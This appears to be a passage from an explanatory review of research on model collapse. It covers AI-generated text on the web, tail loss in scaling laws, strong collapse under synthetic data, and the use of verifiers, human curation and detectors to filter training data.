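Quality filters do catch cruder machine text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. A simple statistical program generates the text by stringing together plausible word sequences. The filters behind FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, keep only 3.0% of the archived maze pages. A search of 443 million FineWeb documents found one maze page, which has a sentence about the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch". Text from a modern language model rarely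 has such obvious faults.

Other choices lower the synthetic share. A laboratory can filter its data with detectors, give more weight to well-known sites, add books and other sources from outside the crawl, or use old snapshots. The series from Visokay and colleagues implies that AI text was on about 2% of pages in early 2023 and 11% in January 2025. Pooling every snapshot since January 2019 would give roughly 6%, a quarter of the share in the latest snapshot. Removing duplicates would raise the share again, because an old page that appears in dozens of snapshots would count only once.

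For text more recent than its old snapshots, a laboratory still depends on newly published pages, where the share of AI-generated material is several times higher than in the archive as a whole.

### What AI text has changed on the web

The damage also depends on how AI pages differ from human ones. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about this, and most of the American adults they surveyed believed each of them. For every fear, the researchers chose something measurable and checked whether it rose or fell with the monthly share of AI text:

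| Feared effect | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range of ideas | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 |
| Artificial cheerfulness | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 |
| More false statements | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 |
| More padding | How far a computer can compress the text | −0.02 |
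| A uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant, but the other four results do not show that the fears are unfounded. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation must reach about a third to be significant, and some of the measures were weak. Fifty fact-checkers each assessed claims from five articles, so at most 250 articles covered the entire period, fewer than eight a month. Overlap in three-character sequences is a crude measure of writing style.

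The two positive results also have a weakness, because anything that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with the spread of AI text. Direct comparisons between pages are better evidence. Pages flagged as AI scored an average of 0.70 for positive sentiment, against 0.34 for the rest. They were also 33% more similar to one another in meaning. Average similarity was 0.070 among AI pages and 0.053 among the others, on a scale where identical texts score 1, so both groups were still very diverse.

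The narrower range of ideas matters most for the data-feedback loop, because new crawls are already somewhat less varied before any model trains on them. But average similarity, like average test loss, can hide the disappearance of rare subjects.

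## What losing rare cases does to scaling laws

Rare subjects matter even to a developer who cares only about average error, because once a training set is large, they are most of what a model still has to learn. If model output omits them, training on more of it should eventually stop lowering test loss. Schaeffer and colleagues list this kind of change in the scaling law as one of eight meanings of collapse. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) derived the form the change should take and looked for it in two experiments. Some of the same researchers later argued that one synthetic sample in a thousand can be enough to cause it.

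### Why the tail drives improvement

The theory uses a model that only memorises, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2021. Its world is an endless list of items, such as facts or skills, each with one right answer. The model gets an item right if the item occurred in its training data, and wrong otherwise. Item number $i$ comes up with probability

$$p_i\ \propto\ i^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1,$$

so a few items are very common and a great many are rare. Word frequencies in real text roughly follow such a power law. The larger the exponent $\beta$, the thinner the tail.

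A sample of $T$ examples probably includes every item more frequent than one in $T$, which means the items up to about rank $T^{1/\beta}$. All the items beyond a rank $k$ together account for about $k^{-(\beta-1)}$ of everything that comes up. The error is the combined frequency of the items that the sample missed, so

$$\text{error}\ \approx\ \big(T^{1/\beta}\big)^{-(\beta-1)}=T^{-(1-1/\beta)}.$$

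With $\beta=3/2$, the error is about $T^{-1/3}$, so a thousand times more data cuts it tenfold. A million real samples cover roughly the 10,000 most common items and leave an error near 1%. A billion samples cover roughly the million most common items and leave an error of about 0.1%.

Improvement is slow and steady because of the rare items in the tail. With only 10,000 equally common items, the error would fall much faster than a power law, reaching about 0.005% after 100,000 samples.

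However, power-law data may not be the only cause of scaling laws. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) cites an experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues in which models' performance on random walks through a network improved as a power law, even though the data had no explicit power-law structure. Losing the tail might therefore harm real language models less than it harms Hutter's model.

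### Cutting the tail and narrowing it

A model's output can lose its tail without anyone intending it. If a generator trained on $T_0$ real samples, it cannot produce items that never occurred among them, so its output stops at about rank

$$k\approx T_0^{1/\beta}.$$

Truncated sampling removes many more rare cases. In the example with $\beta=3/2$, top-p sampling at 0.9 would keep only the 60 or so most common items, and a model trained on the output would be wrong 10% of the time, however large the generator's training set was.

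Sampling at a low temperature $\tau$ narrows the tail, making rare items less frequent without removing them. The exponent changes from $\beta$ to $\beta'=\beta/\tau$, and the error falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta'}$. After a billion samples, the error would be about 0.1% at a temperature of 1, 0.2% at 0.9 and 3% at 0.5. Dohmatob and colleagues say the narrowed tail has a smaller exponent, but their formula gives slower improvement only if the exponent is larger, as it is at a low temperature.

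These figures treat each item as the result of a single random choice. But a language model spreads a fact over many tokens, and truncating the options for each token makes unusual sequences rarer without removing everything past a fixed rank. The researchers found both cutting and narrowing of the distribution's tail in text generated by a fine-tuned Llama 2.

### Where synthetic data stops helping

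For a model trained on $T$ synthetic samples whose tail ends at rank $k$, Dohmatob and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error}\ \approx\ T^{-c}+k^{-c'},\qquad c=1-\frac1\beta,\quad c'=\beta-1.$$

More synthetic data shrinks only the first term, so the error levels off once $T$ passes $k^{\beta}$. For a generator trained on a million samples, the cut is near rank 10,000. With $\beta=3/2$, the error then levels off near 1%, however much text the generator produces. When the researchers limited the model's memory, the formula gained a third term that a larger model can reduce, but the term from the cut stayed the same.

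A small share of real data ends the stall eventually. If $r$ is the real share of the training set, the error starts falling again after about $k^{\beta}/r$ samples. With 1% real data in the example, that is 100 million samples. The table applies the memorising model to these cases, including the constant factors that the approximations leave out:

| Training samples | All real | All synthetic | 1% real, 99% synthetic |
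|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 0.94% | 0.75% |
| 1 billion | 0.09% | 0.94% | 0.42% |
| 10 billion | 0.04% | 0.94% | 0.20% |

At 100 million samples, the mixture contains a million real ones, as many as the generator trained on. From then on, nearly all further improvement comes from the real samples, because the synthetic ones can pass on what the generator learned but nothing further into the tail. A billion mixed samples are equivalent to about 11 million real ones, counting the 10 million in the mixture and the million used to train the generator.

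Generated samples can still be useful to a developer who has little real data. With only 10,000 real samples, the developer would have an error of 4.4%, and could reduce it to just under 1% with enough output from the million-sample generator. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) describes a similar ceiling for synthetic data made from a fixed source. The gap between results and the ceiling shrinks as a power of the amount generated, and the ceiling's height depends on what a given student model could ever learn from the source.

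A developer could also try to buy real data to fill in the missing tail. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that real data starting just beyond the cut restores the original scaling law. They call data from deeper in the tail "worthless", because the items between the cut and that data stay missing and the error still stalls. That word is too strong for any fixed amount of data. With the cut at rank 10,000, real data on every item beyond rank 20,000 would lower the error at which progress stalls from about 0.8% to 0.2%.

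### Another term for every round

If each of $n$ successive generators trains on $T_0$ samples from the previous one, the researchers' formula for the last model becomes

$$\text{error}\ \approx\ T^{-c}+n\,T_0^{-c}.$$

The added error matters only when it is large compared with the first term. A model trained on 1,000 samples already has an error of about 10%, so a generator that misses 1% of cases hardly makes it worse. As developers train on more synthetic data, the first term shrinks and the missed cases become the main source of error.

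For ten rounds of a million samples each, the formula gives an added error of about 10%. In the memorising model, finite samples alone would add less. Tracking the number of copies of each item from round to round gives an error of about 1.7% after ten rounds, because an item can disappear only once and items with many copies are fairly unlikely to disappear. Truncation comes closer to the formula, because each round removes a further slice of what is left. Top-p sampling at 0.9 would remove 10% of the original distribution in the first round, 19% by the second and 27% by the third.

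### Skills that a transformer never learned

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They trained the transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers. The GCD of 140 and 210, for example, is 70. The task has a natural tail because the share of random pairs with a GCD of $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$. Only about one pair in 8,000 has a GCD of 70.

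A transformer learns GCDs in bursts, and each burst can be treated as a new skill. If it has not learned a GCD, it answers with the largest one it has learned that divides the right answer. After 300 million examples written in base 10, the model answered 10 for the pair 140 and 210. The researchers froze models like this one and used their answers, including the wrong ones, to train new models. They compared these with models trained on correct answers. The table gives the number of GCDs up to 100 that the models got right:

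| Number base | Frozen generator | After 1 billion generated answers | After 1 billion correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 17 | 17 | 31 |

No model trained on generated answers learned more GCDs than its generator. The base-10 generator had learned 13 GCDs, none with a factor of 3 or 7, and the models trained on its answers learned only the same 13. Early in training, though, models often learned more GCDs from generated answers than from correct ones. After 60 million examples in base 1000, models trained on generated answers had learned 22 GCDs, compared with 13 for those trained on correct answers, perhaps because the generator had removed the hard cases.

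The researchers then mixed correct and generated answers for three of the bases, training ten models per base at each mixing ratio. They counted how many of the 30 models at each ratio learned a GCD that the generator had not. The count was 27 with only correct answers, 25 with 9% generated answers, 22 with 27%, 17 with 50%, and 0 with 73%.

According to the theory, any share of correct answers should eventually be enough, and the researchers suggest that they stopped too early, after about 3 billion examples. Another possible explanation is that the synthetic data included the rare pairs with wrong answers, whereas the memorising model assumes that rare items are missing. At 73%, most answers for such a pair were wrong, so a model that outputs the most likely answer would repeat the error even with unlimited data. That fits the sharp drop between 50% and 73%. Wrong answers are also easy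 to repair in arithmetic, since a verifier a few lines long could have removed them.

### Llama 2 and regenerated Wikipedia text

For ordinary text, the researchers used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles than the one Shumailov and colleagues used. They cut the articles into 2.2 million overlapping passages of 128 tokens. The model received the first 96 tokens of each passage and generated the last 32, at a temperature of 0.9 and top-p of 0.9. The researchers fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on these endings, used the fine-tuned model to generate new ones, and repeated the process. They trained only added parameters, about 0.06% of the total.

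More data from the first synthetic set helped, but less than more real text did, and more data from the second set helped much less than that. When the researchers replaced a random 2% of the generated endings with the originals, much of the damage disappeared. The curve flattened and then began to fall again, as the theory predicts for a mixture of real and synthetic data.

This does not show that 2% real text restores the original scaling law. A GCD has one right answer, but a sentence can continue in many ways, and the model learns how likely each one is. If 98% of the continuations it trains on come from another model, the probabilities it learns will stay closer to that model's than to those of human writing. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that their result for mixtures holds in full only when each question has a single answer. For text, they expect a weaker, S-shaped version of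 the curve, in which the error cannot fall below the distance between human writing and the mixture.

### When one synthetic sample in a thousand is too many

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines that lower limit with linear regression, the method used in the bounded-error proof. Real labels follow coefficients $w_{\text{real}}$ and synthetic labels follow slightly different ones, $w_{\text{syn}}$, both with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The developer mixes the two kinds of examples and fits a single model by least squares.

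With enough data, the fit settles on a weighted average of the two rules. If $s$ is the synthetic share,

$$\hat w\approx(1-s)\,w_{\text{real}}+s\,w_{\text{syn}}=w_{\text{real}}+s\,(w_{\text{syn}}-w_{\text{real}}).$$

Let $g^2$ be the quality gap, the average squared difference between the predictions of the two rules. For $n$ examples with $d$ features, the error is then

$$\text{error}\ \approx\ \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}+s^2g^2.$$

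More data shrinks only the first term. In the memorising model, one real example is enough to fill a gap, but here every synthetic example pulls the fit towards the wrong coefficients, and if the synthetic share stays fixed, the real examples never outweigh them. The researchers call this strong model collapse. The October 2024 preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* gave 1% as an example of a synthetic share large enough to cause it, and the conference version lowered this to 0.1%.

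The theorem supports the smaller figure, but the damage at that share is tiny. Suppose the noise variance and the quality gap are both 1 and there are 100 features. At a synthetic share of 0.1%, the error levels off at one millionth, and the developer would need about 100 million examples before that minimum made up half of the error. The developer would need a million examples at a share of 1%, and about 10,000 at 10%, which is Pew's estimate for the web.

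Better synthetic data can also help up to a certain dataset size. If the gap is 0.01 and half of the examples are synthetic, including the synthetic examples lowers the model's error until the total reaches about 40,000 examples, and raises it beyond that.

Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on BabiStories, a remake of TinyStories written by the language model Mixtral. Stories generated by another GPT-2 model made up between 0.1% and 100% of the training data. Even moderate shares slowed the improvement from scaling, and the researchers expect that this would eventually lead to plateaus. The evidence that a 0.1% share stops improvement altogether therefore comes from the regression theory, not from these language models.

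### A fixed share and a fixed gap

The result assumes that, as the dataset grows, the synthetic share stays above some fixed level and the synthetic data never gets closer to the real distribution. If either the share or the gap between the synthetic and real distributions shrinks to zero, the remaining error does too.

In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the error goes to zero even if the synthetic share stays at 99%, although very slowly. Each new batch comes from the latest model, so the gap between synthetic and real data narrows as the model improves. In Barzilai and Shamir's proof, every generator learns from all the data collected so far, which keeps the gap small under their conditions. Strong collapse, by contrast, describes the case where the source of the synthetic data is frozen.

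Both cases occur on the web. A page that a model wrote in 2023 keeps that model's errors for as long as crawlers collect it, and a flaw that all models share, such as truncated sampling, does not shrink as they improve. But newer models also add pages with different and perhaps smaller errors. A single fixed $g$ cannot represent this mixture, and nobody has measured $g$ for web text.

A developer who can tell real data from synthetic can relabel or discard the synthetic examples. Dohmatob and colleagues relabelled them with each newly fitted model and then refitted. After five repetitions with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the error again fell as the dataset grew. The procedure undid most of the harm, but the error remained higher than if they had discarded the synthetic half.

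Training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards works better than shuffling them together. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows that shuffling leaves a permanent error, as in *Strong Model Collapse*, while later training on real data can remove errors from the synthetic data. In language experiments on WikiText-103 with a fixed amount of real data, starting with synthetic text from a good teacher model gave a lower loss than real text alone, and the benefit grew with the amount of synthetic text. A mediocre teacher helped less, and only when there was plenty of its text.

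The effect also depends on the kind of synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, in large pretraining runs covering a single round, suitable synthetic data in the right proportion could lower loss even though it contained a narrower range of word sequences. Synthetic textbooks, however, did show the patterns that collapse theory predicts. Losing rare cases is therefore a drawback to weigh against the benefits of synthetic data.

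### Whether larger models suffer more

Larger models can represent finer patterns, including false patterns in synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues studied the effect of size by varying the number of random combinations of features their regression model could use. When the synthetic data was poor, larger models generally lost more accuracy. Once a model has more adjustable parameters than training examples (past the interpolation threshold), however, making it larger may reduce the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

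The best model size also depended on the quality of the synthetic data. With 450 real and 50 synthetic examples, the largest models did best if the synthetic data was good, and medium-sized models did best if it was bad. Very small models were never the best choice.

The researchers saw a similar reversal with GPT-2 models of 12, 18 and 24 layers trained only on synthetic stories. The larger models had lower loss below about 10 billion training tokens but higher loss above about 30 billion. Large language models usually train on many more tokens than they have parameters. The biggest Llama 3.1 model trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, which would put it in the range where larger models do worse, to the extent that tokens are comparable to regression examples.

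Direct evidence on whether synthetic data harms larger models more is mixed. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* reports that raising the synthetic share from zero to 90% harmed a model with 51 million parameters more than one with 16 million, at least for small and medium amounts of training. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that, among models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger ones tolerated about twice the synthetic share for the same loss of performance. All of them stayed within 3% of their original performance up to a share of 20%, and lost 8% to 15% beyond 30%. The second study's models are closer in size to commercial ones, but it tested shares only up to 50%, compared with 90% in the first, so both findings may be right.

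### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

Scaling laws describe average error, but a developer may also want to know how likely a particular rare group is to disappear. Measuring this by running the loop hundreds of times for every possible mixture would take a lot of compute. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) estimates the risk mostly from single rounds of training.

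In their setting, every model trains on 128 examples, some newly collected from the real distribution and the rest generated by its predecessor. The researchers sometimes add random noise to the generated examples to imitate distortion between rounds. They define a rare group and, inside it, a core of its most typical members. A loop counts as a failure if, after six rounds, the core's share of the output is less than half its original level.

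Part of the risk is chance, which the researchers calculate exactly. If 5% of real examples belong to the rare group and a round includes 40 real examples, there is a 13% chance that none of them does. The other part is how a model responds to its training set. This has no simple formula, so the researchers train many separate models on sets with different numbers of rare examples and record how often each produces the group and its core. They then chain the two parts together to get the probability of failure after six rounds.

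The forecasts were fixed before the loops that tested them were run. For nine of ten types of generator on two-dimensional data, the forecast probability of failure was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. Forecasts that ignored the effect of noise on the models were off by 9 to 24 points.

The forecast for the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion sampler DDIM, missed by 16 points. The sampler's output drifted further from the data each round, and by the sixth round, 47% of its samples on the rare side were outliers. A forecast built from single rounds depends on a model responding to the same numbers of rare examples in much the same way every round, and this sampler did not. Shortening its sampling process reduced the average error to 4.9 points.

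In a test on small pictures of clothing, bags were the rare group, at 20% of the images, and T-shirts were the common one. Each round used 72 real pictures and 56 generated ones with noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The noise had made the generated bags less typical and caused the classifier to label some generated T-shirts as bags. A developer who monitored only the share of bags would have seen no problem. The forecast chance of failure was 34.6%, and 35.4% of 192 test loops failed.

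Besides single rounds, Zhang and colleagues needed a few short multi-round loops to collect realistic starting points for their forecasts. The forecasts also depend on measuring the right kind of distortion. When the researchers reused measurements taken without noise, the forecast for the bags fell to 8.8%. The method would be harder to apply to a language model, because a developer must name the rare group in advance, and a training corpus contains millions of rare facts that nobody has listed.

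## Checking and selecting synthetic data before training on it

Strong model collapse happens when developers train on synthetic data without checking it. Developers who generate data on purpose usually check it by running generated programs against tests, comparing mathematics answers with an answer key, or asking a person or another model to pick the best outputs. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) worked out how reliable these checks have to be and tested their result on a mathematical task and on news summaries.

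### How good a verifier has to be

In their theory, a model sorts examples into two classes, and a share $p$ of its labels is wrong. The verifier keeps each correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and each wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. A share $(1-p)\phi$ of all examples is then right and kept, and a share $p\psi$ is wrong and kept. Right labels are in the majority when

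$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Feng and colleagues call $p_*$ the breakdown point. They proved that a simple classifier trained on unlimited verified data matches the best possible classifier if $p$ is below $p_*$ and mislabels every example if $p$ is above it.

Without a verifier, the developer keeps right and wrong labels at the same rate ($\psi = \phi$), and the breakdown point is 50%. A perfect verifier keeps no wrong labels, which raises it to 100%. Suppose a generator is wrong 70% of the time and the verifier keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. The breakdown point is then 75%, which is above the generator's error rate, so the data is good enough even though 44% of the kept labels are wrong. A verifier that kept only 9% of right labels and 3% of wrong ones would work just as well, but the developer would have to generate ten times as much data to keep the same amount.

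Results are less clear-cut than the theory. In simulations with limited data and a verifier whose dividing line was 15 degrees off, the classifier performed best at around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, also object that the theory treats synthetic data as noisy labels and doesn't account for how a generator's mistakes depend on the example. If a generator always mislabels one kind of example, a verifier can discard the wrong labels, but no correctly labelled examples of that kind will remain.

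### Eigenvalues and news summaries

For the mathematical task, Feng and colleagues trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the five eigenvalues of a five-by-five symmetric matrix. They counted an answer as right if its total error was below 1% of the eigenvalues' total size. When the model took the most probable token at each step, it got 20.2% of matrices right. When it kept 50 candidate answers instead, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices. But the model's probabilities did not reliably identify the right candidate, since the one it rated most probable was right for only 19.2% of matrices.

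The researchers then trained new transformers on the generator's answers. Without verification, even a model trained on 10 million answers, 50 times the size of the generator's training set, performed worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. They also weakened the verifier by letting a random share of wrong answers through. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which means the verifier could let through roughly 54% of the wrong answers.

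They consider 0.65 close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts. But the generator was right only 20.2% of the time, so its error rate was about 80%, and at the 0.65 setting only a third of the kept answers were right. The wrong answers probably did less harm than the theory assumes because many were near misses. The generator came within 2% on 66.9% of matrices.

To test news summarisation, the researchers used 307,000 English articles with professionally written summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of them, had it summarise all the articles, and trained new models on selected summaries. They scored the new models' summaries by how many words each shared with the human one.

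| How the researchers selected summaries | Result |
|---|---|
| At random | Worse than the generator with the same amount of data, nearly equal with more |
| Most words in common with the human summary | Better than the generator at every amount |
| Most predictable to a fine-tuned Llama 3 | About the same as random selection |
| Most predictable to the generator itself | Better than the generator |

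Training on the best eighth of the synthetic summaries, chosen by comparison with the human ones, produced a better model than training on all 307,000 human summaries. The result shows that the generator had produced many good summaries, but not that a developer can do without human ones, since the selection required one for every article. The researchers also used the same word-overlap measure to select the data and to score the models, which favours this method.

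The fine-tuned Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator but was no better than chance at choosing among the generator's summaries. In the theory, a verifier's value depends on both its accuracy and how its mistakes relate to the generator's. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring $p_*$ before training. It tracked the final results closely in all their experiments.

### Where the extra information comes from

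A generator's samples depend only on its parameters and the prompts it receives, so writing more answers to the same questions adds no information about the right answers beyond what its parameters already contain. A verifier's decisions also depend on an outside source, such as an answer key, a test or a person's knowledge. Each decision to keep or discard an answer carries up to one bit of information from that source, and choosing the best of 50 candidates carries up to 5.6 bits. Training on the selected answers passes this information to the new model, which can therefore become more accurate than the generator.

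The generator's ranking of its eigenvalue candidates added nothing because it came from the same parameters as the candidates. In the news experiment, by contrast, the generator summarised articles it had never trained on. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain from self-selection to these new articles and to a shift towards articles that were easier to summarise.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, proved that filtering by a model's own confidence can prevent collapse under certain conditions, even when all the training data is synthetic. This is consistent with the eigenvalue result, because errors can stop growing without the model learning anything new. Filtering by confidence also tends to favour typical outputs over rare ones, so the data can lose variety even when error stays bounded.

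A model trained repeatedly on verified synthetic data also picks up the verifier's errors. Yi and colleagues studied linear regression with a verifier that has an approximate range for the correct coefficients and accepts data consistent with it. Over many rounds, the model converges to the centre of that range, whatever the correct coefficients are. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges, but not the values it converges to.

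Suppose the right value is 10, but the verifier uses 10.5 instead and accepts samples within 1 of that. The first model's estimate is 9, and its samples vary around that with a standard deviation of 1. With plenty of samples, the accepted ones average about 10.1, so the error drops from 1 to 0.1 in one round. In the next round the estimate rises to 10.4, and it eventually settles at 10.5, so a developer would have done best to stop after one round.

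A good verifier can still sustain improvement over many rounds of retraining. Yi and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own verified output. Its digits became sharp and looked comparable to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, whereas retraining without verification degraded them severely.

### Learning from checked answers in mathematics and code

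Filtering can't help with a problem that the generator never solves. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an outside source of answers, most of which can be wrong. In each round, the model tries every problem several times and a checker keeps the right answers. Problems the model fails to solve go to the outside source. At least a share $\beta$ of the outside answers must be right, but the right ones need not be identified. The next model trains on the checked answers and all the outside ones.

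When the outside source solves a problem, the next model sometimes reproduces the solution, and the checker can then recognise and keep it. The set of unsolved problems shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\beta$ per round. If 10% of the outside answers are right, the theorem guarantees 99% accuracy after 74 rounds with high probability, as long as the outside answers carry little weight in training. The theorem assumes a perfect checker and a model that reproduces its training frequencies exactly, and it covers only problems in the training set.

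Amin and colleagues tried this with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, running five rounds on 7,000 school mathematics problems and separately on 374 small programming tasks:

| Training data | New mathematics problems solved | Training programs solved at first try | Training programs solved within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.9% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| All of the model's answers | 15.3% | 22.7% | 39.6% |
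| Only its right answers | 37.1% | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Its right answers plus outside ones | 44.6% | 69.0% | 84.0% |

In mathematics, the model's own correct answers worked as well as human-written solutions, which gave 36.9%. The outside answers came from another copy of the original Gemma 2, which made a fixed number of attempts at the problems the current model had failed. The researchers used the answer key to select its correct answers. The extra gain therefore came from more attempts and checking, not from a more capable teacher. On new programming tasks, adding outside answers made little difference.

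Reinforcement learning with automatic graders, which laboratories use to train models on mathematics and code, is also a data-feedback loop because the model learns from its own output. The model writes answers, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The grader is a strong verifier because it checks each answer against a key or a test. Yi and colleagues point out that such training is designed to achieve a high reward, not to recover the distribution of real data. A model can therefore get much better at solving problems without becoming a better model of human writing.

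In the programming experiments, training Gemma 2 on all its own answers reduced the variety of its solutions. Its first-try success did not change, but the share of tasks it could solve within 32 tries fell from 69.8% to 39.6%, a loss that a developer tracking only first tries would have missed. Filtering the answers before training prevented most of this loss and nearly tripled first-try success. However, the model trained on filtered answers could solve no more tasks within 32 tries than the original. It had mainly learned to solve reliably what it could already solve occasionally.

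Filtering also favours easy problems. If the model tries every problem eight times, a problem it solves half the time contributes four right answers on average, while a problem it solves 1% of the time contributes 0.08. Using outside answers for the problems the model failed counteracts this. In mathematics, the score was 44.6% with outside answers to failed problems, compared with 42.0% with outside answers to random problems.

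### When people choose what to keep

People select synthetic data even when they don't mean to train a model. The image generator Midjourney returns four pictures for a prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of a favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects only these enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when models are repeatedly trained on output selected in this way.

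They give each picture $x$ a reward $r(x)$ and assume that people choose a picture with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. If people choose from a very large number of pictures each time, the distribution after $t$ rounds is

$$p_t(x)\ \propto\ p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}.$$

Training a model on the pictures people kept produces the distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims for, without anyone having to specify what people like. The pull towards the original model weakens with every round. The average reward rises to its maximum, and its variance falls to zero. Styles tied for most popular can coexist, but any style that is even slightly less popular eventually disappears.

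When people choose from four pictures at a time, as in Midjourney, training on their choices quickly shifts a model toward what they prefer. Suppose a model initially produces two styles equally often, and people prefer one of them in 73% of direct comparisons. If each round trains only on the chosen pictures, that style makes up 68% of the output after one round, 91% after three and 98% after five. If half of each training set is real data with equal shares of both styles, the preferred style levels off at about 65%. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that including real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best distribution, while selecting preferred outputs still raises the reward.

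*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data (2025)* shows the same drift on CIFAR-10, where the model produced more and more aeroplanes, the class assumed to be most preferred. It also shows that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model from people who deliberately chose misleading pictures.

### When selection speeds up collapse

A verifier that compares synthetic samples with a narrow set of real ones may discard good samples because they differ from that set. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* studies this problem for institutions that cannot pool their data, such as hospitals and banks. It proves that if each round keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, variance shrinks to zero even when the developer keeps all earlier data, which would otherwise preserve most of the variance.

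The shrinkage follows a power law. Suppose the data follow a single bell curve and each round keeps the quarter of samples closest to the true mean. With large samples, the pool's variance falls to about 10% of its original level after ten rounds and to 1% after 100. The verifier removes the tail even though its target is exactly right, because it favors typical samples.

The experiments divided real images among ten parties in a skewed way, so that each party saw mainly some of the categories. In each round, the researchers generated four times as many images as they needed and kept a quarter. They added the selected images to a pool of earlier synthetic ones and trained the next model on a random sample of it. These were the results after ten rounds, with lower FID and higher recall being better:

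| Selection method | CIFAR-10 FID | CIFAR-10 recall | Faces FID | Faces recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the average of one party's images | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Matching the spread of one party's images | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Scores from all parties combined | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, both methods that relied on one party's images did worse than random selection. They did better on faces, probably because faces are similar enough that even a skewed reference set is useful. When every party had a representative sample, selection helped on CIFAR-10 too. The combined method lets parties score images against blends of real and synthetic data without exchanging the originals. The pool never contained the original real images, so the comparison tests selection methods in an especially harsh loop.

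A coarse check can also miss damage within a category. In the clothing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a verifier that accepted anything the classifier labelled a bag would have kept both the mislabelled T-shirts and the less typical bags.

### Filtering by origin instead of quality

A developer who crawls the web often has no known answers to check texts against, but may be able to estimate which texts people wrote. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. Turgeman and Tirer's bell curve converges to the truth with any constant share of fresh real data. But in classification, choosing the classifier that makes the fewest errors on all the accumulated data can stop improving once more than half of each new batch has synthetic labels. If the previous model is wrong about a case and supplies 60% of its new labels, the wrong label stays in the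 majority. The paper proves that other algorithms can still learn the right answer at any level of contamination, though the proof does not account for the computation they would need. For estimating an average, giving the original data more weight helps when the synthetic share is high, and this requires knowing only when the data arrived, not who wrote each example.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated Text Detection Prevents Language Model Collapse*, used a detector to estimate the probability that each text was human-written, then resampled the training data so that texts that looked human-written appeared more often. In tests with GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models of 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, this prevented collapse and improved performance when the training data contained enough human text.

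An imperfect detector can still be useful. If 35% of new pages are synthetic and a detector catches 72% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of human pages, removing the flagged pages lowers the synthetic share to 13%. The remaining pages are the ones the detector scored as most human, but they may not be accurate or varied.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole collections of text instead of single documents. They measure the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. They compare these three numbers, $f$, with their average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in text from before generative models were common:

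$$s=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

A high score means that a collection differs from older text by more than ordinary variation would explain. The score ranked collections by their degree of contamination, even when the text came from model families that weren't used to develop the score. But a simple threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended until the researchers corrected how they set it. They also set a separate threshold for each field, because legal text, clinical text and code are naturally repetitive.

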